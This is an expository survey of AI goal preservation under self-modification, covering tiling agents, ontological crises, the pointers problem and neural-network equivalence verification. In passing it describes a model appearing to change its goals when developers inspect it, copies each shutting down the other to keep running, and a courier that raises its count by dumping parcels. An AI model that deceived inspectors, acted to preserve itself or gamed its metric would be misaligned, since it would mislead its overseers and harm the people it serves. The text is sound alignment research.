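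Both pairs of researchers regarded the remedies as partial, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open how a self-modifying agent should decide when it is uncertain about the world. The obstacle may matter less for such agents. Löb's theorem restricts what T can prove, but an agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need a proof. It can be 99% confident that if its successor judges an action good, the action is good. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this point to Stuart Armstrong, who did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. They sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations.

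Small doubts about each successor compound over many generations. If each of 100 successors independently has a 99% chance of deserving its predecessor's trust, the chance that all of them deserve it is about 37%.

### How small errors can grow

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined what happens to the theorem about realistic agents when the agent is slightly imperfect. They found that the result depends heavily on the type of imperfection.

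They begin with an agent that knows its goal and its environment perfectly but doesn't always choose the best action. They call it an ε-optimizer if its expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best achievable. Suppose its choices now will lead to a loss of δ at step t, measured from the point of view of someone living at step t. From today's point of view, that loss counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ. An ε-optimizer can accept it as long as γᵗ⁻¹δ ≤ ε, so the later loss can be as large as

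δ = ε / γᵗ⁻¹,

up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ), which is everything there is to lose when utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step. The bound grows exponentially with t.

If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent can achieve at most 10, so its error is a thousandth of the total. It can still install a successor that will behave perfectly for 66 steps and then achieve nothing, because discounting shrinks the loss of 10 to just under 0.01. With γ = 0.99, total failure becomes acceptable from step 918. The loss is tiny to someone whose values really are discounted like this, but it is a serious problem if the designers care about the distant future and used a discount only to make planning easier.

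The loss from errors of knowledge doesn't grow in this way. An agent that optimises perfectly, but whose utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ), which is 0.2 with the numbers above, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. Tětek and colleagues also give bounds that don't grow over time for agents with slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong discount. Such an agent chooses perfectly given its nearly correct beliefs and preferences, so it never installs a successor that is worse according to them, and the original error doesn't accumulate. If an agent combines errors of knowledge with any error in optimisation, the exponential loss becomes possible again.

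These results are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that comes close to the exponential bound, but they don't claim that imperfect agents typically deteriorate so badly. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, that nobody corrects it, and that its errors never exceed a fixed size. A model in which large errors are possible but rare might give different results.

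The theorem also suggests repeated checks as a safeguard, provided that whoever does the checking has not deteriorated too. If the agent is still an ε-optimizer when reassessed at step t, its policy at that point falls at most ε short of optimal. The damage comes from checking the successor's distant behaviour only at the beginning, when discounting gives it little weight.

### The timing problem

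The discussion so far has assumed that the agent has a reason to keep its goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that means-end reasoning doesn't give it one. The paper disputes the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because this makes it better at achieving them.

Suppose a courier gives up its goal on Monday night and leaves Tuesday's parcels in the depot. The deliveries were not due until Tuesday, when it no longer had the goal. According to the objection, the courier therefore never failed to take the means to a goal it had at the time. The objection is only that dropping a goal is not a mistake in means-end reasoning, which is consistent with the fact that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely.

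The natural reply is that Monday's goal already covered Tuesday's parcels. On Monday night the courier could choose an option that led to deliveries or one that prevented them, and it chose the one that was worse by the goal it had then. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes the general claim that an agent caring only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action it can foresee would alter that function. The same comparison appears in the realistic value function, which assigns 0.5 to the replacement and 5 to the original.

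A defender of the objection can answer that the courier may plan with its present goal and still treat failed deliveries as irrelevant if they happen after it has dropped the goal. But then its goal seems to be "deliver parcels for as long as I want to" rather than "deliver parcels". Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to an agent whose utility function covers the parcels whatever the agent later wants, not to one whose goal stops counting when the agent gives it up, so the timing problem doesn't refute the theorem.

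The objection still somewhat weakens Omohundro's argument, which is meant to apply to almost any advanced system, whatever its goals. A system whose goal concerns only its next step is indifferent between two equally good actions, even if one of them also rewrites that goal. Anyone who predicts that an AI will protect its goals therefore has to show both that it is intelligent and that its goals extend into the future in the right way.

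### What the theory requires of a successor

None of this work requires the successor to be functionally identical to the original. Everitt and colleagues' theorem requires the successor's actions to be as good as the original's, judged by the original utility function, in situations the agent's own choices lead to. The successor can break ties differently, and it can behave terribly in situations it would never have reached by its own choices. A tester who sets up an unusual chess position could therefore see terrible moves from a successor that satisfies the theorem. The successor also doesn't need to store the original goal, since a table of optimal moves would do. This requirement is weaker than preserving goal representations, and it depends on a judge who still has the old utility function.

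Checking whether an improved successor behaves the same way as the original on tested inputs doesn't help much, because the successor may act differently while pursuing the same goal, just as a courier who finds a faster route to the same address would fail a step-by-step comparison with the old route.

The tiling agents come closest to the standard of preserving goal representations. The predecessor establishes from the successor's code that the successor contains the same definition of a good action, G, and uses it in the same way. A self-improving AI would need this standard if it couldn't predict its successor's actions. Tětek and colleagues' result adds a requirement of competence, because a successor can have exactly the right goal and still choose badly enough to let later versions drift from it.

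Trained networks don't fit these theories well. The predecessor's proof starts from a rule it can read in the successor's code, and a trained network has no such rule. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows how each modification will change its policy, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. Developers cannot reliably predict what a round of fine-tuning will do, and in experiments it has changed behaviour that nobody was trying to alter.

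The theorems about realistic agents also cover only changes that the agent chooses by its present utility function, whereas training adjusts the weights regardless of what the network was pursuing. And they assume that the environment doesn't respond to the modification itself, which is false when developers inspect a model and decide whether to release it. A model with goals of its own could then gain by changing them, or by appearing to, just as the courier gained by changing its utility function where the blackmailer could see.

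Even a model that chooses how to train its successor lacks the main advantage of the agents in the theorems, which can consult their own utility functions. A language model has no guaranteed access to whatever its weights encode, and somebody has to check its description of its own goals like any other output.

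## Philosophical arguments on whether goals are the same by reference or by representation

A tiling agent approves a successor after checking that both contain the same definition of a good action. But an exact copy of a definition may refer to something different from what the original refers to. Suppose an AI courier is programmed to maximise a count called "delivered". In its home depot, the count goes up when a customer takes a parcel. The owner copies the software to a second depot, where an older scanner raises the count as soon as a parcel leaves the van. The code is identical in both depots, but the second courier soon works out that it can raise the count by dumping its parcels at the roadside.

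The two couriers have different goals if we compare goals **by reference**, which treats two goals as the same when they are about the same things in the world. They have the same goal if we compare **by representation**, which treats two goals as the same when the agents encode or receive them in the same way.

The distinction comes from the philosophy of language. Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1892 that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for Venus but present it differently, so someone can understand both names and not know that they name the same planet. He used "reference" for what an expression stands for and "sense" for the way the expression presents it.

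Goals can differ in the same way. Imagine that one agent wants as much water as possible in a tank and another wants as much H₂O as possible. The first has never learned any chemistry, so it pumps water from the river, while the second also burns hydrogen. An examiner who compares encodings will report two goals. But if someone teaches the first agent that water is H₂O, it will start burning hydrogen too. Counted by reference, the agents differed only in what they believed, like couriers with different flood forecasts. (This assumes that "water" covers steam. If it doesn't, an agent that fills the tank with steam has found a real difference between the two goals.)

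Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the reverse mismatch is also possible, where two people have the same representation but refer to different things. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth, neither of whom knows any chemistry, can have exactly the same things going on in their heads, yet they refer to different liquids when they say "water". What a word refers to therefore depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. The courier in the second depot is in much the same position as the person on Twin Earth.

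A definition from de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) can make comparing goals by reference precise. He treats a value as a pair ⟨o, v⟩, where o is an outcome and v is how much the agent values it. The outcome is the set of all possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which it happens. Two agents then have the same goals if they have the same pairs, however they store them.

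### Copies that want to keep themselves running

An agent's surroundings matter most when its goal mentions the agent itself. Suppose an agent on machine A has the goal "keep me running", and someone makes an exact copy of it on machine B. Power runs short, so only one machine can stay on, and each agent can turn off the other machine. Each agent reads which machine it is on and turns off the other one.

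The two agents are exactly functionally equivalent, because each would have made the other's choice if given the other's input. No test that gives both the same inputs can tell them apart. Their goals are the same by representation but differ by reference, because one agent is trying to bring about a world in which A runs and the other a world in which B runs.

The word "me" follows a rule that philosophers call its character. In the lecture notes *Demonstratives*, a character is a function from the context in which someone uses an expression to what the expression stands for in that context. The copies share a character, K, but K(A) and K(B) are different outcomes. The goals of two copies of the searching chess program differ even more when the copies play each other. If we write their utilities as functions of which colour wins, one copy assigns 1 to a win for White and the other assigns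 −1. Their goals are then as far apart as possible by Gleave and colleagues' distance.

Counting by reference is not always right for goals of this kind. A company that sells 10,000 cleaning robots wants each one to clean its own owner's house. If copying preserved the referent, every robot would try to return to the test house and clean that instead. The company therefore needs the goal to have the same character in every robot. But someone predicting whether two copies will fight over the power supply needs to know what each copy's goal refers to.

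An upgrade raises a further difficulty, because "me" may have no settled referent. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, argues that AI systems don't need to cling to a narrow idea of the self as a single instance. At least three readings are available to an agent that wants to keep itself running:

| What "me" refers to | After a move to a new machine | After fine-tuning |
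|---|---|---|
| This running process | Gone | Gone |
| These exact weights | Still there | Gone |
| The line of versions | Still there | Still there |

Under the first reading, an agent should resist every upgrade that restarts it, while under the last it should welcome any upgrade that helps the line survive. All three readings may lead to the same behaviour until someone proposes an upgrade.

### What happens to a goal when the world model changes

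Most goals don't mention the agent, but they still depend on its world model. An agent that learns will sometimes replace that model, which can cause what *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an ontological crisis. The agent defined its goal in terms of the old model, and the goal may not be well defined in the new one. The paper's first example is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If its designers give it a quantum model, atoms are no longer fundamental and may not appear in the model at all. The utility function then needs inputs that the new model doesn't supply, and the agent can't plan until it fixes the mismatch.

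*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against a view it calls reductive utility, in which a utility function assigns a number to each complete physical configuration of the universe. The crisis is worst on this view, because a new theory of physics replaces every input to the function at once.

An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own sensory inputs, since these stay the same when its explanation of them changes. But it would then be like the courier that counts "delivered" signals. De Blanc rejected this solution because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world.

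He proposed translating the goal instead. Let U be the utility function on the states of the old model, O₀. If φ maps each state of the new model, O₁, to a state of the old one, then U∘φ is a utility function on the new model that gives each new state the utility of the corresponding old state. Since a new state may have no exact counterpart, φ can instead map it to a probability distribution over old states.

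De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, stays where it is if it walks into an end wall, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four squares are worth 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it finds out that the corridor has five squares.

The square worth 1 used to be both the last square and the fourth from the left, but the corridor is longer than the agent expected, so these are now different squares. De Blanc thought it most plausible that the agent should go to the last square, though he allowed that going to the square next to it could just about be defended.

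To find φ, he looked for translations that let each model stand in for the other. Write Tˣ for the table of probabilities that action x leads from one state to another, A for the table of what the agent sees in each state, and ψ for a second map, from old states to new ones. The agent can predict the effect of x in the new model by translating its state into the old model, applying the old table there and translating the result back. If the translation is good, ψT₀ˣφ will be close to T₁ˣ, and A₀φ will be close to A₁. The same should hold in the other direction. His program therefore tried to minimise

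Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. The best φ that it found matches the squares like this:

| New square | Old counterpart |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent goes to the right end, as de Blanc thought it should. The formula doesn't include the goal. It matches the two right ends because the agent sees the same thing and stops at the wall in both.

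The same φ translates other goals less well. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, the new squares would be worth 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the agent would now value the third square about half as much as the second, even though the third may never have been part of its goal. The translation also predicts poorly in the middle of the corridor. One step right from the third square leads to the fourth, but predicting that move through the old model gives the fourth square only a 36% chance and the right end about a 50% chance.

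De Blanc called his method ad hoc and acknowledged that it works only for models with a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions, and that it would take too much computation for large models. His program also found several local optima, meaning solutions that no small adjustment improves, and he reported the best of ten runs. An agent that stopped at a different optimum might have ended up with a different goal. The method's deepest weakness may be that the search returns its best translation even when every translation is bad, which a faster computer wouldn't fix.

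### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent has to translate its own goal, and Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, found the same difficulty between a person and an AI that is trying to help. People's values mostly concern latent variables, which are inferred within a world model and not observed directly. Someone who wants other people to be happy, including people they will never meet, would not be satisfied if everyone merely looked happy. But "happiness" is a variable in that person's world model, and the model could be wrong about what exists.

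The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to such a variable, and what "correspond" means. Sometimes there is clearly an answer. Wentworth thinks that an alien with a very different world model could still recognise trees, because trees form a repeated pattern, and examining one helps to predict what others will be like. But a variable such as "perpetual motion machine" probably corresponds to nothing.

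If an AI uses a person's model of the world, it inherits the model's mistakes, but if it uses its own better model, the variables the person cares about may not be defined there. A self-improving AI faces the same choice between its predecessor's model and its own. Asking the predecessor to rate outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from their rankings. People give low rankings to worlds where the pictures include mass graves, and the AI concludes that they prefer killings that go unreported.

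Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, later proved when a variable is guaranteed to have a counterpart. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each variable must account for everything the two parts have in common, so that once you know its value, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other. Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if she could work out her variable's value from either part alone.

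If each part reveals the value of Alice's variable, then the parts have that value in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything the parts have in common, so it must determine the value of Alice's. It is also necessary that each part reveal Alice's variable, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, and Alice's guarantee has to hold in both cases.

Temperature approximately meets the condition in a gas at equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable region, and once you know it, learning the details of one region gives you almost no further information about a distant one. So the agent with the new quantum model has better prospects than de Blanc's example suggests. If the new model makes the same predictions about those regions as the old one, and one of its variables accounts for what the regions share, that variable determines the temperature whether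 or not the model contains atoms.

The theorem improves on searching for the best available translation because it gives a reason to expect a good one. But many things people care about may not meet its condition, and an agent often changes its model because the old predictions failed. The theorem also guarantees only that a successor could express the old goal in its own terms, so the successor might understand the goal perfectly and still pursue something else.

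### The person who cares about ghosts

Wentworth also asked what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts, if they don't exist. The obvious reply is that the AI needn't do anything, since ghosts that don't exist can't be unhappy. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) accepts this reply and then makes the example harder.

In Demski's version, a person and almost everyone they know try to please the ghosts of their ancestors. They explain why honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives matter in terms of what the ghosts want. Learning that there are no ghosts would therefore threaten most of the person's morality. An AI that understood the person well enough could still predict how they would revise their values and help them on that basis, so he adds that the person wouldn't trust the revision. They know they would eventually settle on something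 to believe, but they don't accept in advance that it would be good.

He describes three ways the person might react. They could give up the explanation but keep the values, so that they still think lying is wrong. They could give up every value they used to explain by ghosts and keep the rest, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they could try to separate the values they would have come to hold anyway from those that the belief in ghosts had distorted.

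Neither criterion singles out one of these reactions as preserving the goal. If we compare goals by representation, all three reactions change the goal, because each removes the ghosts from the person's account of what matters. If we compare them by reference and look only at the actual world, "please the ghosts" referred to nothing, so it would be the same goal as "build a perpetual motion machine", which can't be right. The two goals differ if we treat them as sets of possible worlds, as de Font-Reaulx does, but then the person has nothing to do in a world without ghosts.

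Knowing why the person valued honesty would help show whether their goal changed. De Font-Reaulx objects that a utility function records that someone values being vaccinated, but not that she values it because she doesn't want flu. If the person valued honesty only as a means of pleasing the ghosts, giving it up changes their plan but not their goal. Their goal does change if they valued honesty for its own sake and mentioned ghosts only when asked to explain it. Two people with the same utility function could differ in this respect, so an examiner who had read the function correctly could still misjudge whether their goals had changed. Someone who has never had to choose between honesty and pleasing the ghosts may also be unable to say why they valued honesty.

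### A courier that learns about theft

A self-improving AI will rarely lose its main concept altogether, as the ghost believer does. More often, it will find that one concept covers two things. Suppose the old courier's model has a single state, "delivered", which begins when a parcel reaches the doorstep. The successor has a better model and discovers that thieves take some parcels, so it has one state for parcels that have reached the address and another for parcels that have reached the customer. In a day, the successor can either leave 1,000 parcels on doorsteps, where thieves will take 150, or hand over 900 in person.

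| Plan | Parcels that reach the address | Parcels that reach the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Doorstep | 1,000 | 850 |
| In person | 900 | 900 |

The successor should leave parcels on doorsteps if "delivered" meant reaching the address, and hand them over in person if it meant reaching the customer.

Suppose a model has the goal of getting packages delivered, and it has two successors. One counts a package as delivered when it reaches the address, and the other when it reaches the customer. Comparing representations doesn't show which successor kept the goal. If the encoding must stay the same, both fail, and so does almost any system that improves its concepts. The standard of preserving goal representations is looser, because it allows a translation between the old structure and the new one. Both successors meet this standard, because one translation maps "delivered" to the address and another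 maps it to the customer. Each successor therefore contains a translated version of the old goal, and each would start avoiding deliveries if someone reversed the sign of that version. The standard can't distinguish between them unless it also restricts which translations are acceptable.

If goals are counted by reference, a model's concepts can change while its goals stay the same, provided that something other than the concepts fixes what they refer to. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the view of Putnam and Saul Kripke that a word's reference is fixed by a chain of use leading back to an original naming. People can therefore refer to something they know very little about, or even have false beliefs about. On this view, a successor model can correct its predecessor's beliefs about deliveries and still be talking about deliveries. A rival view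 holds that a concept gets its meaning from its role in a network of other concepts. Millière and Buckner note that revising any part of the network then threatens to change every meaning in it, which would make it impossible for a learning system to keep any goal for long.

Many theories hold that an internal state represents what it has the function of detecting. Millière and Buckner explain why with the example of a frog whose neural state usually responds to flies and sometimes to bees. If the state represented whatever triggers it, it would mean "fly or bee", and the frog could never make a mistake. On these theories, a state gets its function from a history of selection, which for an AI includes its training. Two systems with identical weights and different histories could then have different goals.

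The courier's history won't settle the question, though, if every parcel that reached an address in training also reached the customer. The developers couldn't simply have rewarded real receipt, either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a training objective can't depend directly on variables that are latent for the developers. Whether customers received their parcels can influence training only through evidence such as scans and complaints.

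Demski suggests asking what the old agent would accept as a better guide to the things it cares about. His example is depression, which many psychologists regard as a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no single hidden cause. An AI that understood depression this way might have no variable for it, and it would be a disaster if the AI settled for convincing people that they had been cured. Yet someone with a simpler concept of depression could still come to trust the AI's judgement of how depressed they were more than their own, as they might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's. The AI's estimate has to match the truth. If it had to match the person's own estimate instead, the AI could pass the test by fooling them.

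An old courier that already trusted customers' reports over its own scanner could use this test to approve the successor that counts parcels received. But a courier that had no view about what counts as better evidence couldn't choose between the two successors, so a designer who wants the test to work has to give the agent such views in advance.

People don't seem to have a general method for carrying their values over to a new world model that an AI could copy. As far as Wei Dai could tell in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), people keep their old world models and values and add rules for using the new physics in limited circumstances. This works well enough for someone who learns about atoms and still cares about trees, but a self-improving AI that did the same would plan with a model it knew to be wrong. The wiki entry *Ontological crisis* also warns that changes in an AI's world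 model could go undetected until they cause harm.

### Whether there is always an answer

In some of these cases, there may be no fact about which successor has kept the goal. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives an argument that points toward this conclusion. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. One person decides that the world contains no real heat and stops valuing it, while another goes on valuing heat, now understood as moving particles. Both have resolved their confusion, both are consistent, and neither wants to change. So someone who is still confused can't use consistency to decide which of the two to become.

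Arbital replies that when something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should value that other thing in the same way unless there is a good reason not to. On this view, heat is not an illusion, because the moving particles are the heat. A useful check is to ask what someone would have valued if they had grown up knowing the truth. Arbital's default is a norm for what an agent should do when the facts leave the question open, so it doesn't refute the claim that they do.

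The default is easy to apply to heat and water, but harder to apply when a concept splits. Arbital gives the example of people who had valued the heat of fires and the heat of chilli peppers as a single thing. When they learn that the two are different, they might go on valuing both, or they might have a reason to value only one. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an AI that wants to make diamonds and treats carbon atoms as basic elements of its world model. If it later learns that carbon nuclei can have different numbers of neutrons, it will have to decide whether they all count, and its old model never distinguished them. The default is even harder to apply to ghosts, because they turn out not to consist of anything.

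But even when the old goal leaves a question open, it can rule out most of the answers. Only two of the five squares in de Blanc's corridor could plausibly be where the agent should stand. The courier's old goal may not settle whether parcels should go to the doorstep or into the customer's hands, but it clearly rules out dumping them at the roadside. Demski wants an AI to fail gracefully when no good translation exists, which for the courier could mean stopping to ask its owner which parcels should count.

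An agent has to ask what its goal means before it builds a successor. Arbital notes that an agent that no longer values heat won't be persuaded by arguments for valuing it, and that one that still values heat won't be persuaded to stop. Similarly, a successor that counts doorsteps and one that counts customers would each sincerely confirm that it had kept the original goal.

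## Mathematical proof that two networks compute the same function

Proving that two networks compute the same function doesn't require settling what a goal refers to. The proof covers every input, including those no tester would think to try. Computers can find such proofs for some small networks, but the method hasn't scaled to networks anywhere near the size of a modern language model.

### Different weights, same function

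Comparing weights doesn't show whether two networks compute the same function. Most research on proving that two networks are equivalent in this sense concerns networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(4) = 4 and ReLU(−4) = 0.

A network with one input, x, and one unit multiplies x by 2, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by 3, which gives 3·ReLU(2x). A second network has the two weights swapped and computes 2·ReLU(3x). Both output 6x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so both compute the same function, 6·ReLU(x).

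The same trick works on any unit in a larger network. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) points out that we can multiply everything that goes into a ReLU unit by a positive number and divide its output by the same number without changing the network's behaviour. We can also reorder the units in a layer, or add a unit that never affects the output. Every network therefore has a huge number of equivalents with different weights, and nobody can tell from the outputs alone which one produced them.

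A change can also be invisible for a worse reason. Suppose someone adds a second unit to the first network, so that it computes

3·ReLU(2x) + 100·ReLU(x − 99).

The new term is zero for every x up to 99, so the changed network gives the same output as the original there. At x = 100, the original outputs 600 and the changed network outputs 700. A tester who tries only inputs between 0 and 10 can't discover the difference, even with a billion tests.

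The problem is easy to see in a formula this short, but in a large network the same effect could be spread over thousands of weights. A verifier is a program that searches for proofs, and it doesn't have to try inputs one at a time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a proof covers every input in a specified region, while a test checks only one. A verifier given the region from 0 to 10 would correctly prove that the two networks agree there, but the developers still wouldn't know whether they agree at x = 100.

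### Exact, epsilon and top-1 equivalence

Let f be the old network, g the new one and X the region of inputs that the proof has to cover. Verifiers work with three definitions:

- **Exact equivalence:** f(x) = g(x) for every x in X. If X contains every possible input, this is exact functional equivalence.
- **Epsilon equivalence:** ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in X, so the outputs never differ by as much as ε.
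- **Top-1 equivalence:** f and g give their highest score to the same answer for every x in X.

In the behavioural standard, ε was the share of test cases on which the versions could disagree. Here it is the largest difference allowed between their outputs on any input in the region.

The two looser definitions, epsilon equivalence and top-1 equivalence, do not imply each other. Suppose a chess network scores two moves at 0.51 and 0.49, and its successor scores them at 0.49 and 0.51. Each score has changed by only 0.02, but the successor plays the other move. If the successor had instead doubled every score, it would play the same moves even though its scores were very different. Epsilon equivalence is therefore more useful when the output is a quantity, such as a steering angle, and top-1 equivalence is more useful when the output is a choice.

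If no score changes by more than τ, the top answer stays the same on any input where it leads the runner-up by more than 2τ, because the top score can fall by at most τ and the runner-up's can rise by at most τ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this to transfer guarantees from a pruned network, one with some of its weights removed, to the original.

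### Why proofs are hard to find

A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches between zero and positive. We can therefore decide exact equivalence by dividing the inputs into cells in which nothing switches, and comparing the two linear formulas in each cell. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes such a procedure. The network with the added unit needs only three cells:

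| Inputs | Original | Changed network |
|---|---|---|
| x up to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x from 0 to 99 | 6x | 6x |
| x above 99 | 6x | 106x − 9,900 |

The formulas differ in the last cell, so the networks are not equivalent, and any x above 99 is a counterexample.

But the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of units. Each unit is either on or off, so 84 units have up to 2⁸⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10²⁵. Many combinations never occur, but even a better method probably can't avoid exponential growth in every case. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) shows that proving epsilon equivalence over a region is coNP-complete, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) shows the same for top-1 equivalence.

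Finding an input on which two networks differ is an NP-complete problem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to confirm, and anyone who has such an input can confirm it by running both networks. "Complete" means that a fast general method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Proving that no such input exists is the complement of this problem, which is what the "co" in "coNP-complete" stands for. No known kind of short proof works in every case, and a billion failed attempts to find a difference don't show that there isn't one.

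Jagielski and colleagues illustrate why exact equivalence is hard to check. They construct two networks that differ only on inputs that solve a subset-sum puzzle, in which the task is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total. A program that could always decide quickly whether the networks were equivalent could also decide quickly whether the puzzle had a solution, and nobody knows how to do that.

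These results describe the worst case, and verifiers settle many actual pairs of networks in seconds. But developers can't count on getting an answer. A modest increase in network size can make a proof take far longer, and if the verifier runs out of time, developers still don't know whether the two networks compute the same function.

### How a verifier compares two networks

Most verifiers save time by tracking ranges of values instead of checking every cell. Suppose the original network computes 6·ReLU(x), the compressed one computes 6.1·ReLU(x), and x runs from 0 to 10. A verifier that analyzes the networks separately finds that the original's output lies between 0 and 60 and the compressed network's between 0 and 61, so the outputs could differ by as much as 61. Even for two identical copies of the original, this method would give a bound of 60, because the separate ranges don't record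 that both networks receive the same x.

Differential verification tracks the difference itself through both networks, one layer at a time. Let u and v be the values entering a layer in the two networks, and W₁ and W₂ the layer's weights. Before the ReLU units, the results differ by

W₁u − W₂v = W₁(u − v) + (W₁ − W₂)v,

plus any difference in the constants that the layers add. The first term carries forward the difference so far, and the second adds the effect of this layer's changed weights. In the example, u and v are both x, so the outputs differ by 0.1x, which is at most 1. With two identical copies, both terms stay at zero all the way through, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through a case in which this proves the copies equal.

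The ReLU units complicate the calculation. If a unit is on in both networks throughout the region, the difference passes through unchanged, and if it is off in both, the difference disappears. If the verifier can't rule out a unit switching between on and off within the region, it may have to use a range wide enough to cover every possibility. This extra width builds up over the layers and can cause a false alarm, where the bound exceeds ε but the true difference doesn't. The verifier then splits the region in two and repeats the process on each half, until it has proved every piece, found a real counterexample or run out of time.

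Teuber and colleagues built this method into a tool called VeryDiff in 2024 and gave it two minutes per problem. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, VeryDiff proved epsilon equivalence between an original network and its pruned version in 150 cases, compared with 121 for the best general-purpose verifier they tried. For networks that read handwritten digits, it proved 352 cases, compared with 175. The general-purpose verifier was better at finding counterexamples to equivalence for the digit networks.

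*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) notes that the advantage depends on the networks having the same architecture and similar weights. Compressed models fit these conditions much better than redesigned successors do.

Developers can also put the verifier inside the compression process. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) does this for quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. The program picks a small number of bits for each layer, and a verifier then searches near the reference examples for an input on which the top answer has changed. If it finds one, the program adds that input to a list and picks new bit counts that keep the top answer the same for every input on the list. It stops when the verifier proves that no such input remains near the reference examples.

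### Exempting inputs on which the old network is unsure

Tracking the difference between the two networks did not help VeryDiff prove top-1 equivalence. When two answers are nearly tied, a tiny difference in scores can change which one ranks first. Teuber and colleagues also point out that top-1 equivalence over a large region is usually false, and so can't be proved, because pruning nearly always changes some answers.

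They therefore proposed a weaker property, δ-top-1 equivalence. The new network has to give the same top answer only where the old network's confidence is at least δ. Classifiers usually compute confidence with the softmax function, which turns scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). An answer with confidence δ must lead every other answer by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

At 90% confidence, the top answer's score leads every other score by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. By the earlier rule about leads, the top answer stays the same as long as no score changes by more than 1. A bound on the difference between the networks is now useful because the verifier can ignore near-ties.

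Teuber and colleagues tried this on networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, using regions much wider than small neighbourhoods around single examples. VeryDiff proved 77 cases, compared with 18 for the general-purpose verifier. Some of the guarantees were very narrow, however, because for three of the networks both tools could cover only inputs on which the old network was at least 99.99999% confident.

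This exemption is reasonable for sorting particles but worrying for judging goals, because the old network may well have low confidence in the unusual situations where a changed goal would do the most damage.

δ-top-1 equivalence causes another problem for a self-improving AI, which would produce a long series of versions. The third version has to match the second only where the second is confident, but the second may be unsure about inputs on which the first was confident. Two δ-top-1 proofs therefore don't guarantee that the third version agrees with the first on any input. Epsilon proofs can be combined, but the guarantee gets weaker, because 100 changes that are each within ε may add up to almost 100ε. Exact and ordinary top-1 equivalence carry over from version to version without loss if every proof covers the same region.

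### The size of networks that proofs can handle

Verifiers have improved a lot, though they started with very small networks. In 2021, Teuber and colleagues described a rival tool as working well on pairs of differently structured networks with a combined 84 ReLU units. The largest networks that Matos and colleagues quantized had 300 units each. The largest networks in VeryDiff's tests had three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, or about 2.9 million weights, but the input regions for these networks contained only small alterations to particular images.

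More recent work has much the same limits. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the closely related problem of whether one network gives similar outputs for any two similar inputs. Its 817 test problems again come from ACAS Xu and from small image classifiers for things like digits and traffic signs. The method can still fail to prove properties that are true.

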